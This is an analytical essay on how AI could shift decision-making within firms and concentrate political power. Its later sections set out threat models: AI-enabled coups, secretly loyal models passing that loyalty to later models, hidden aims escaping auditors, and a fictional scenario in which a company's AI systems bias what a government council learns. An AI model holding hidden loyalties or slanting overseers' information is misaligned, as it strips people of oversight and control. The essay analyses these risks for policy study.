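The model is about ownership, because the owner of an asset can decide whatever a contract leaves open. For example, a headquarters might have two managers who each run a cafe. The three first agree on who will own the cafes. Each then makes investments that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they bargain over what the business has earned.

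A manager who owns her cafe could carry on alone if the bargaining failed. She therefore keeps more of what her effort produces and has more reason to make it. But if headquarters owns both cafes, it can coordinate them, for example by moving staff to whichever is busier. Two numbers describe the trade-off:

- The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which an investment becomes more valuable when headquarters directs the cafes together. If λ is 1, there is no gain.
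- Local autonomy, α, is the share of an investment's value that a manager could still produce in her own cafe without headquarters. It runs from 0 to 1.

The three divide the earnings by a rule called the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds over every order in which they could join the business. Let v be the value that a little more investment by one manager adds when she works with headquarters and has only her own cafe. The part of her reward that depends on ownership is

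λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafes

v/6 + αv/2 if she owns her own.

The last term has a weight of one half because she joins before headquarters in half of the possible orders, and can then produce only what she could produce alone. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafes. So whenever this condition holds, central ownership produces more in total. If α is 0.2, for example, λ has to exceed 1.6.

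The result changes if a cafe is useless without its manager's knowledge and she cannot pass that knowledge on. When headquarters bargains with one manager, owning the other cafe no longer helps it, because it cannot run that cafe without the other manager. Headquarters then has the same incentive to invest whoever owns the cafes, but managers who don't own theirs cannot carry on alone, so they have less incentive to invest. Local ownership therefore produces more, which is Hayek's conclusion in terms of incentives.

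AI could make this knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect it to digitize old records, learn skills from transcripts of experts at work and find patterns that no person has noticed. Headquarters could then own the knowledge along with the cafe, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α would apply again. AI could also pass headquarters' knowledge to the managers, which would make local ownership more practical. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think headquarters would keep its advantage where decisions strongly affect one another.

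### When headquarters can handle only some of the cafes

Even if all the knowledge can travel, headquarters may not be able to make sense of it. With N similar cafes, of which headquarters can process the information of only K, central ownership produces more than local ownership if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

The table gives the coordination gain this requires for ten cafes.

| Cafes headquarters can process (K) | α = 0.2 | α = 0.6 |
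|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

When α is 0.2 and headquarters can process information from only two of the ten cafes, central ownership is sure to be better only if coordination makes investments more than six times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters process information from all ten, about 1.25 times as valuable is enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that models can already take in hundreds of pages at once and search far larger databases for relevant facts.

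The formula only compares headquarters owning all ten cafes with owning none. If headquarters could take over just the two it can process, the same reasoning suggests that doing so would be worthwhile once λ exceeded about 1.2. AI might therefore centralize a firm gradually, as headquarters became able to handle more units. The model also assumes that coordination is worth the same whether headquarters combines two cafes or ten, which is unlikely in a real chain.

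These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership can also be better when λ is below the threshold, for example if headquarters' own investments matter much more than the managers'.

The conditions identify the arrangement that produces the most in total, but they do not predict who will take control. The model assumes that the parties choose ownership cooperatively, but a real chief executive might take over decisions that local managers make better, simply to have more control. A manager with a 20-year franchise contract might refuse to give up her cafe even if the chain could run it better. A change in ownership also need not change who decides, since headquarters can own every cafe and still let the managers choose the menu.

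### What might people still do better?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several reasons why some decisions might stay local. One is that people may keep advantages over machines, such as dexterity, reading faces and voices, handling rare cases, and learning from a few examples. Their evidence for these advantages dates from 2025 or earlier, and some of it now looks weak.

Dexterity is probably the weakest reason for leaving decisions to people on the spot. A person may still fold laundry or button a shirt more reliably than a robot, but this protects the person's job more than their discretion. Employees at Mrs. Fields made the cookies, but a program at headquarters determined when they baked them.

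The argument that has weakened the most is that AI does well on common patterns in its training data but fails on rare cases with few examples. The mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 did so with an AI model, which had no earlier proof to imitate. AI can therefore help solve at least some problems that nobody has solved before.

However, a local manager's problem, unlike a mathematical one, often isn't written down in full. A cafe manager may notice that her baker has started asking for cash and avoids talking about next month, and suspect that he is about to go bankrupt. If nobody records these signs, a better model at headquarters won't help. People's remaining advantage may therefore lie less in reasoning than in noticing things that no system has recorded.

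Firms can reduce that advantage by recording more. Reporting every customer's quirks to headquarters, such as a purchasing manager's habit of never signing anything in August, used to be too expensive. A company that records its sales calls could now have a model search all of them before each negotiation. But employees may object to the recording, or have their important conversations where they aren't recorded.

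Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not assume that AI has already reached this level. They wrote for a volume about AI that can do all human cognitive work, and in their slides they reply that the objection about human advantages "fights the premise" of the workshop. Their conclusion is therefore about what would follow from such AI, and it applies to the systems of late 2026 only where those systems can already do the manager's thinking.

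They also explain why an economy run entirely by AI might keep some decisions local. Signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act by itself, and a drone in combat may have only milliseconds to react. Contracts between machines would also fail to cover some events, and someone or something on the spot would have to respond. They answer these points by noting that communication keeps improving, and that in studies from 2025 a single AI agent often did better than a team of agents. But those studies compared ways of completing a task, so they don't show that one agent at headquarters would run ten cafes better than ten managers who each had a strong agent.

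Laws and people's preferences can also keep decisions local. Privacy rules can stop a firm from pooling its data, licensing rules may require a doctor or pilot to decide, and people may want a human judge even if a program would be more consistent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that local decisions may have an advantage in turbulent periods, so centralization may not necessarily rise steadily.

Employers may also want their staff to keep learning. *From Automation to Augmentation* cites research showing that an employer may leave a decision to an employee even when an AI system is more accurate, because the employee would otherwise have less reason to develop good judgement.

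### A rival model

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) reach different conclusions from Garicano's model, in which workers take problems they can't solve to a manager. Ide and Talamàs assume that people in a firm have no conflicting aims and that one worker's problem doesn't affect another's, so the centre gains no advantage from coordinating their work.

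People in the model differ in the share of problems they can solve, and a manager can supervise more workers if they need less help. Any firm can rent AI agents, all of which can solve the same share of problems, and computing power is plentiful compared with people's time. The effect on people depends on how much the AI knows:

- Basic AI knows as much as a typical worker. It makes routine work cheaper, so firms want more managers, and the most knowledgeable workers become managers.
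- Advanced AI knows as much as a typical manager. It makes help cheaper, so firms want more workers, and the least knowledgeable managers become workers.

In a 2024 version, Ide and Talamàs worked out how this affects firms that have both workers and managers. They found that basic AI makes these firms smaller and more centralized, while advanced AI makes them larger and more decentralized.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that answering one question takes a tenth of a manager's time in each period, as in the first example of Garicano's formula. A manager can then supervise 50 workers who solve 80% of their problems, but only 20 who solve half of them. If basic AI turns the more knowledgeable workers into managers, the firms that disappear are the largest ones, where workers asked for the least help. If advanced AI turns managers who can solve 90% of problems into workers,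 100 of them can share one manager, and they pass only a tenth of their problems to that manager.

| | Firm size | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and Hitzig | Larger | Move up |
| Ide and Talamàs, basic AI | Smaller | Move up |
| Ide and Talamàs, advanced AI | Larger | Move down |

Researchers therefore could not distinguish Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction from Ide and Talamàs's prediction for advanced AI just by showing that firms using AI grow. They would also have to find out where those firms make their decisions.

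The AI of late 2026 is hard to match to a row of the table, because Ide and Talamàs assume that AI has a single level of knowledge. A real system may know more contract law than a firm's managers and less about a particular customer than the firm's newest recruit. The effect also depends on what firms allow AI to do. If it can only give advice, the least knowledgeable people tend to gain most. If it can also do the work by itself, total output is higher, but the most knowledgeable people gain most.

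The effect could also change over time. Shirangi and Pittinsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design*, expect firms to first automate routine tasks without changing who decides, then centralize decisions as AI takes on harder tasks. After that, a firm might stay centralized or use AI to move decisions back down. This resembles Malone's forecast that decisions would move up and then down, but it will be hard to disprove because it allows for either outcome.

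### What has happened in firms that use AI?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say the early evidence is largely consistent with their predictions. Most of it is about earlier computing, such as the systems at Walmart and Mrs. Fields, and the spread of retail chains. They leave testing whether firms that adopt AI move decisions to the centre to future research.

One of their few examples from AI seems to support the opposite conclusion. Their slides list startups built around AI among centralized organizations, and quote a co-founder of one of them, Gamma. A product manager there needed better analytics and, rather than ask a data team for help, built a system that anyone could use. In Garicano's model, letting workers find answers for themselves in this way moves decisions down the hierarchy.

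Newer studies mostly measure what jobs people hold and who uses AI, which is indirect evidence about who decides. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2022) used résumés to follow listed US companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018. It measured investment in AI by the share of employees with AI skills. In companies where that share grew by one standard deviation more, the share of junior employees rose by 1.6%, while the shares of middle and senior managers fell by 0.8% and 0.7%.

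How top-heavy a company was in 2010 did not predict how much it would invest in AI, so the result is not simply due to flatter companies investing more. But the companies that invested most also hired more graduates with technical degrees, who may have started in junior posts. A rise in the share of junior staff also doesn't show that they gained authority. The AI of those years made predictions from data but could not write a report or run a project, so the study is weak evidence about the effects of today's systems.

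Many companies have since cut management layers. Fortune (2026) cites a survey of 15,000 professionals by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, in which about 41% said their companies had trimmed layers the year before. Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was raising the number of staff per manager to remove layers and speed up decisions. The survey doesn't show that AI caused these cuts. Large American companies were already removing senior posts in the 1990s, and an executive may find it easier to blame a cut on AI than on weak demand.

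Wider spans of control add little to this evidence, because they follow from having fewer layers. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) predicts both and shows how they are connected. If a firm has E front-line workers and D levels of supervision, the average span is

E^(1/D)

In a firm with 1,000 workers, each manager supervises an average of 10 people if there are three levels of management, and about 32 if there are two. A firm that removes a level without losing workers must therefore give its managers more people to supervise on average, whether they delegate more or just work longer hours.

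Studies seem to disagree about whether senior or junior workers use AI more. Makridis, in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, analysed Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 US employees and found that by early 2026, just over 40% of senior leaders used AI frequently, compared with just over 20% of employees who managed nobody. But Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, found that early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones. Their data came from 1,764 organizations that had used the company version of ChatGPT for six months.

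Both findings could be right. The surveys show what share of each group uses AI often, while the ChatGPT records show how much people use it once they have started. Neither shows who gains authority. A junior analyst who sends 50 messages a day may be settling questions she used to take to her boss, or she may be writing more reports for her boss to judge.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that some employees use AI even though their employers haven't adopted it. It found that workers used AI for their own tasks in 23% of firms, mostly for writing, analysing documents and looking things up. When the firm isn't involved, workers may gain some real authority that isn't shown on any organization chart, because they decide what to ask and how much of the answer to use.

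The evidence on firm growth is mixed. Babina and colleagues cite their earlier finding that companies which invested in AI gained employees, mainly by developing new products. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI more broadly performed better, but that using it to run business functions was associated with falling employment. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their workforce. With AI, sales could again grow faster than headcount, as Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang found with earlier computing.

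AI might also widen the gap between large and small companies. Chatterji and colleagues found that the listed US companies that bought the company version of ChatGPT were larger and more valuable than those that did not. But established companies may find it harder to benefit from AI, and startups may gain more. MIT Sloan describes research by Kristina McElheran and colleagues on tens of thousands of US manufacturers in 2017 and 2021, which found that performance fell after firms adopted AI before it improved, and that the disruption was a particular problem for established firms. Chatterji and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kim and Koning, which found that startups built around AI were smaller and flatter than comparable firms.

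Together, these studies give some support to the view that firms that use AI tend to be flatter, but they don't establish whether AI moves decisions up or down. Researchers could test this by asking plant managers the questions Bloom and his colleagues used, before and after their firms adopt AI, and comparing the answers with those from similar firms that don't adopt it. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* adds that researchers would need independent measures of the results of important decisions. Otherwise they might credit AI with changes that came from giving the hardest work to the best managers.

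### Could the supplier gain discretion?

All of these studies look for a shift in discretion between the top and bottom of a firm. Replacing managers' judgement with a rented AI model may also move some discretion outside the firm.

Neither model covers a firm that depends on a particular AI supplier. Ide and Talamàs assume that every firm can rent the same AI on equal terms, and in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, headquarters owns the knowledge it takes from its managers. Suppose a cafe chain rents an AI that has learned to run its cafes. The chain then depends on the supplier for knowledge it used to get from its managers. If no other AI can replace it, the supplier can bargain for a larger share of the profit, much as a manager with unique local knowledge could. The chain has much more bargaining power if it can easily switch to another supplier or an open-weight model.

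The supplier also influences what the model recommends. *Behavioural feasible set* describes three levels of control. The supplier trains the model towards values such as safety and honesty, the firm writes instructions for it, and employees ask it questions. A firm that uses a commercial model can change its own instructions but can't undo the supplier's training.

The study used 20 business dilemmas to test how much this matters. In one, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing and monitor the levels, or stop until it finds the cause. Each model answered every question 50 times without any pressure, then again after being told about shareholders' interests, competition or a looming bankruptcy. The table shows how often a model that had mostly recommended the cautious option switched to mostly recommending the other one. Each dilemma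 counts three times, once for each kind of pressure.

| Model | Dilemmas where it first favoured caution | Changes under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

The two versions of Llama provide the best evidence that training caused the difference, because they are otherwise the same model. But that training also taught the model to follow instructions, so we can't attribute its effect entirely to the supplier's values. Results also varied by supplier. In dilemmas about harm to outsiders, the recommendation changed in 78% of cases with GPT-5 mini and 11% with Claude Haiku 4.5. A firm's choice of supplier therefore partly determines which of the firm's priorities will affect the model's recommendations.

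These were all small models, so the exact rates probably don't apply to the strongest models of late 2026. The descriptions of pressure were also deliberately simple, whereas a real company could explain its reasons at length. A model that keeps advising a factory to find the source of contamination may also be giving good advice.

The company can still ignore that advice, so it keeps formal authority. The supplier gains real authority only if managers usually follow the model or let it act by itself. Even then, like the designers of the Dutch student-grant system, the supplier makes general choices that apply to a huge number of cases, most of which it knows nothing about. It does not decide what a cafe should serve on Tuesday. Senior managers could gain authority over local managers at the same time, because they choose the supplier and write the instructions.

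This kind of influence would be easy to miss. Records of how often managers override a system show when they disagree with its recommendations, but not which options the supplier's training has made it unlikely to recommend. To find those options, a firm would have to give the same case to models from several suppliers and compare the answers.

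## Could AI concentrate political power in ways that computers did not?

A company that depends on one AI supplier may lose some control over its decisions, but its employees can still object to them. Some researchers fear that AI will eventually remove this check from both companies and governments, because their leaders will no longer need anyone else's work.

### Why rulers need other people

The researcher Rose Hadshar makes most of this argument in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an article for a career-advice organization. It has five steps:

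1. Large undertakings need many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million.
2. Those people can refuse an order, delay it, quit or tell outsiders about it. Leaders therefore have to convince them that what they are doing is at least acceptable.
3. Earlier computers did calculations and kept records, but people still had to do most of the other work, so they kept this power.
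4. AI that could do nearly all of the work, including that of officials and soldiers, would let a small group carry out plans that most people would refuse to join.
5. If courts, elections and rivals with their own AI failed to stop the group, it could decide matters for everyone else.

Suppose a minister wants to spy on the opposition illegally, and each person who takes part has a 1% chance of exposing the plan. If n people take part and decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is

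0.99^n

This is about 5% with 300 people and 90% with 10. Real people influence one another, so the figures are only a rough guide. But they show why replacing most of the staff with software could matter even if a few people remained.

Simpler software has already had a milder version of this effect. A Dutch official who thought a rule was unfair to a particular student could once bend it, but nobody has that chance when a program decides nearly every case.

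The fourth step also assumes that AI would obey. Developers already train models to refuse some requests, and Hadshar suggests training them to follow the law, so AI could in principle be harder to misuse than people. But whoever controls the training can remove those limits, and retraining a model is probably much easier than changing soldiers' minds.

### Seizing power with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar consider how a small group could use AI to take over a government on purpose. The 80,000 Hours article describes three ways to do this with military AI:

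- A head of state could have the military's systems trained to obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal.
- An AI company could secretly train a model to serve its executives. If the model helped to build later models, it could pass this loyalty on to them.
- A group with much better hacking tools than anyone else could take over or disable many military systems at once.

Researchers have trained models to have hidden aims, though Hadshar describes the early examples as basic and easy to detect. Such aims could become much harder to detect if one company's AI were far better than anything its auditors had.

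Some past coups needed few people. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and only ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. Small groups can succeed when the rest of the army stays out, perhaps because other soldiers fear bloodshed, believe the coup is popular or don't understand what is happening until too late. Plotters can therefore already find enough people to start a coup, and their main difficulty is the people who might stop it. If AI systems replaced most of the army and obeyed the plotters, far fewer people would be in a position to stop a coup.

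Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and partial automation may not be enough to change that. An army that used AI for only a third of its work would still have many soldiers who could resist. A government could make a coup harder by buying AI systems from several developers, so that no single person or company controlled them all.

### Losing influence without a plot

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power to AI without anyone plotting it. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. Firms and governments may replace people with AI because it is cheaper or because their rivals have done so. Each replacement can be sensible by itself, but together they leave most people with less bargaining power.

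Even leaders could lose influence in this way. A minister who takes time to question an AI system's advice may fall behind a rival who follows it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore consider possible outcomes in which no human is in control, unlike a successful coup, which leaves a few people in charge.

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, focuses on what rulers gain from looking after citizens. The title refers to the "resource curse", the idea that governments with plenty of oil money have less reason to invest in their people. Suppose educating a child costs a government $150,000, and the child will later pay $400,000 in tax. Even a ruler who cares only about money would gain by building the school. If AI takes over most work and the child will later pay only $50,000, the same ruler would gain more by closing the school and taxing the AI companies instead.

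But rulers also respond to voters, and oil has not had the same effect everywhere. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its citizens have kept control of the money. So the effect of AI revenue probably depends heavily on the institutions a country has when the money arrives.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that people themselves may invest less in education if AI makes some skills less valuable. Education is associated with political participation and stable democracy, so this could weaken citizens politically even where the government keeps its schools open. They call the size of this effect an open question.

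### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar also imagines a future in which power becomes extremely concentrated without anyone openly seizing it. In 2029, a fictional company called Apex AI builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government puts all the country's AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

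By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and a rival, but the proposal fails after the council's economic models predict disaster. By 2035 Apex and its former rival could take over openly, but their executives don't need to, because the companies' systems draft most proposals, evaluate the options and determine what information other council members receive.

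In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the council keeps formal authority while the companies gain real authority. This shift happens only if nobody can check the advice. In Hadshar's scenario, less advanced models can't detect the bias, and most citizens' personal AI advisers come from the same two companies. A council with a strong independent model, or staff who could build their own forecasts, would be much more likely to notice the bias.

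Companies can also gain political influence in more familiar ways. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name two:

- Lobbying. A firm that earns more from a favourable law can afford to spend more to get it. They cite a 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, which found that US policy matched the preferences of economic elites and organized interests more closely than those of average citizens.
- Control of information. A company whose AI answers questions, summarizes the news and chooses what people see can influence public debate.

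Oil companies already lobby and newspaper owners already favour candidates, but AI could make both kinds of influence cheaper and more personal. Hadshar gives the example of a separate campaign to win over each member of Congress, though she is unsure how persuasive such campaigns would be.

A company might even become too rich for governments to control. The world spends roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour, and a company with the only AI able to replace that labour could earn a large part of this sum. Walmart, the company with the most revenue in Hadshar's figures, has revenue equal to about 0.6% of world output. If an AI company started with that share and grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would match the rest of the world in about 22 years and reach 99% of the total about 20 years later. If it doubled in size every year, it would take about 8 years to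 reach the first point and another 7 to reach the second.

Throughout that time, the company would have to stop rivals from copying its technology and stop governments from taxing or nationalizing the company. That makes this outcome much less likely than ordinary political influence, which a company can gain without a lasting monopoly.

### Would existing rulers gain, or newcomers?

According to reinforcement politics, computing usually strengthens whoever already controls an organization. If this also holds for AI, presidents and generals should gain more from it than AI companies. A president who controls the military's budget may be able to demand loyal AI systems openly, while a company would have to hide that it had made its systems loyal to itself.

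| Version | Does anyone have to plan it? | Who gains | What earlier computing suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup | Yes | The plotters | Officials who choose the systems have the best opportunity |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Possibly no human | Organizations that computerized still needed many people |
| Intelligence curse | No | Rulers and owners of AI | Chinese counties provided fewer public goods after introducing digital surveillance |
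| Concentration without a coup | Not necessarily | Companies that supply AI and advice | Computer suppliers dominated markets without controlling governments |

The Chinese evidence supports only part of the intelligence curse argument. Surveillance gave officials less reason to keep everyone content, but the counties still needed people's work and taxes.

AI companies differ from IBM and Microsoft in ways that could make the record of computer suppliers less reassuring. An AI company can use its best model itself without selling it to anyone. Its customers also can't fully inspect what they buy, so a government might rely on biased advice for years. A newcomer is therefore most likely to gain power over a government that can't quickly replace its AI or independently check it.

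### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit how its AI could be used by the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the dispute developed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the defence department told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

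On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said he would otherwise declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

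Both sides said they were trying to prevent an abuse of power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for firm limits to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, which he thought only the president and the American people should control.

Hegseth's objection raises a real problem. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to their limits. A company in that position would have a say in military decisions without a mandate from voters. Similarly, Hadshar notes that government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

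Anthropic had little control over Claude once the military had it. The limits on Claude's use existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. It could refuse to supply the next model, but Hegseth said he had many other vendors who had never raised these concerns. One supplier's refusal therefore limits a government only if no other willing supplier is good enough. Having fewer suppliers would make each refusal more effective, but would also give each company more power over the government.

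Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. But the court said the department was free to choose its AI supplier. The ruling protects a company from punishment for speaking out, but does not give it a right to restrict what the military does.

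The government has prevailed so far in the second case. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation. The court weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

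On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of November the case was still open.

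The existing rulers have mostly prevailed so far, as reinforcement politics would predict. But the government still wanted Anthropic's technology. On 4 March, the day Anthropic learned of its formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. After Anthropic announced its more powerful Mythos model in April, White House officials discussed working with the company, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. Anthropic had more bargaining power when it had a model that other vendors could not easily match.

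The case also shows employees using influence that AI might remove. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers compete with it. They could take that risk partly because AI companies still need skilled staff. If AI did the research, the companies would have less reason to care what those employees thought.

### Would the change be slow enough to manage?

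The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades. Researchers may improve AI methods quickly, but companies then have to turn them into reliable products, and organizations have to change how they work. The two expect people to stay in control of AI during this process, and many jobs to consist of supervising it. If they are right, laws and institutions would have time to adapt.

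The progress of 2026 doesn't refute them, because they distinguish between what AI can do and how widely people use it. AI became much more capable during the year, yet very few US firms told Bonney and colleagues that it had reduced their workforce. AI researchers in a survey that Hadshar cites also expected a large gap, giving a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be automated by 2116. The survey predates this year's progress, so the first date may now look late.

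However, power could concentrate long before most firms have changed. A coup that relied on AI would need it only in the armed forces and perhaps a few ministries, and the American military was already using Claude in 2024. Institutions slowed military adoption somewhat. Anthropic's top-secret clearance took 18 months, and the Defense Department tests each new model before using it. But an AI laboratory can start using its own model as soon as the model is ready. If everyone else takes years to adopt AI, the laboratory's advantage may grow.

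For now, a better protection may be that nobody can fully trust the most powerful systems. Hadshar points out that people who want to seize power may hesitate to use AI that could turn on them. The reports that Anthropic and OpenAI struggled to control their unreleased models make this danger more credible. But the danger would deter only people who took it seriously, and it would disappear if researchers learned to make AI reliably obedient.

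### Would central control work?

The economist Daron Acemoglu asked this question in the title of a 2023 article, *Would AI-Enabled Centralized Control Work?* Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list the article among policy analyses similar in spirit to their own. The answer depends on what a ruler wants to achieve.

A ruler who wants a productive economy needs accurate information from people who may have good reasons to hide it. Soviet ministries preferred to keep data from the planners, and a stronger model would not have made them share it. AI has become much better at analysing what a government knows, but it can't analyse what nobody has recorded. A ruler who only wants to stay in power needs much less information, perhaps only who the opponents are and where to find them. So central control could keep a ruler in office even if it fails as a way to run the economy.

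Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that central control leads to stagnation. He thinks it works well for refining a known technology but badly for finding new ones, because discovery requires many people to try different ideas. The Soviet Union concentrated its electronics research in Zelenograd, a centrally controlled city, and fell behind the competing companies of Silicon Valley. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones. But about two thirds of Japan's research went into improving processes, and its growth stalled when innovation shifted to software.

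Frey's evidence about AI is now out of date. He pointed out that language models had grown 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but still scored only about 5% on a reasoning test called ARC, while a leaner method scored over 20%. Large models have since become much better at reasoning problems. His argument about competition has held up better, because the companies that made this progress were competing with one another. It is still unclear whether a single developer with no rivals would keep exploring new ideas, or whether it could have its AI systems do so.

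But stagnation would not necessarily bring a ruler down. The Soviet Union lasted almost 70 years, and its slow growth endangered its leaders partly because they had richer rivals abroad. Hadshar notes that a single power controlling the whole world would face no outside threats. Such a regime could stagnate for a very long time without losing power.
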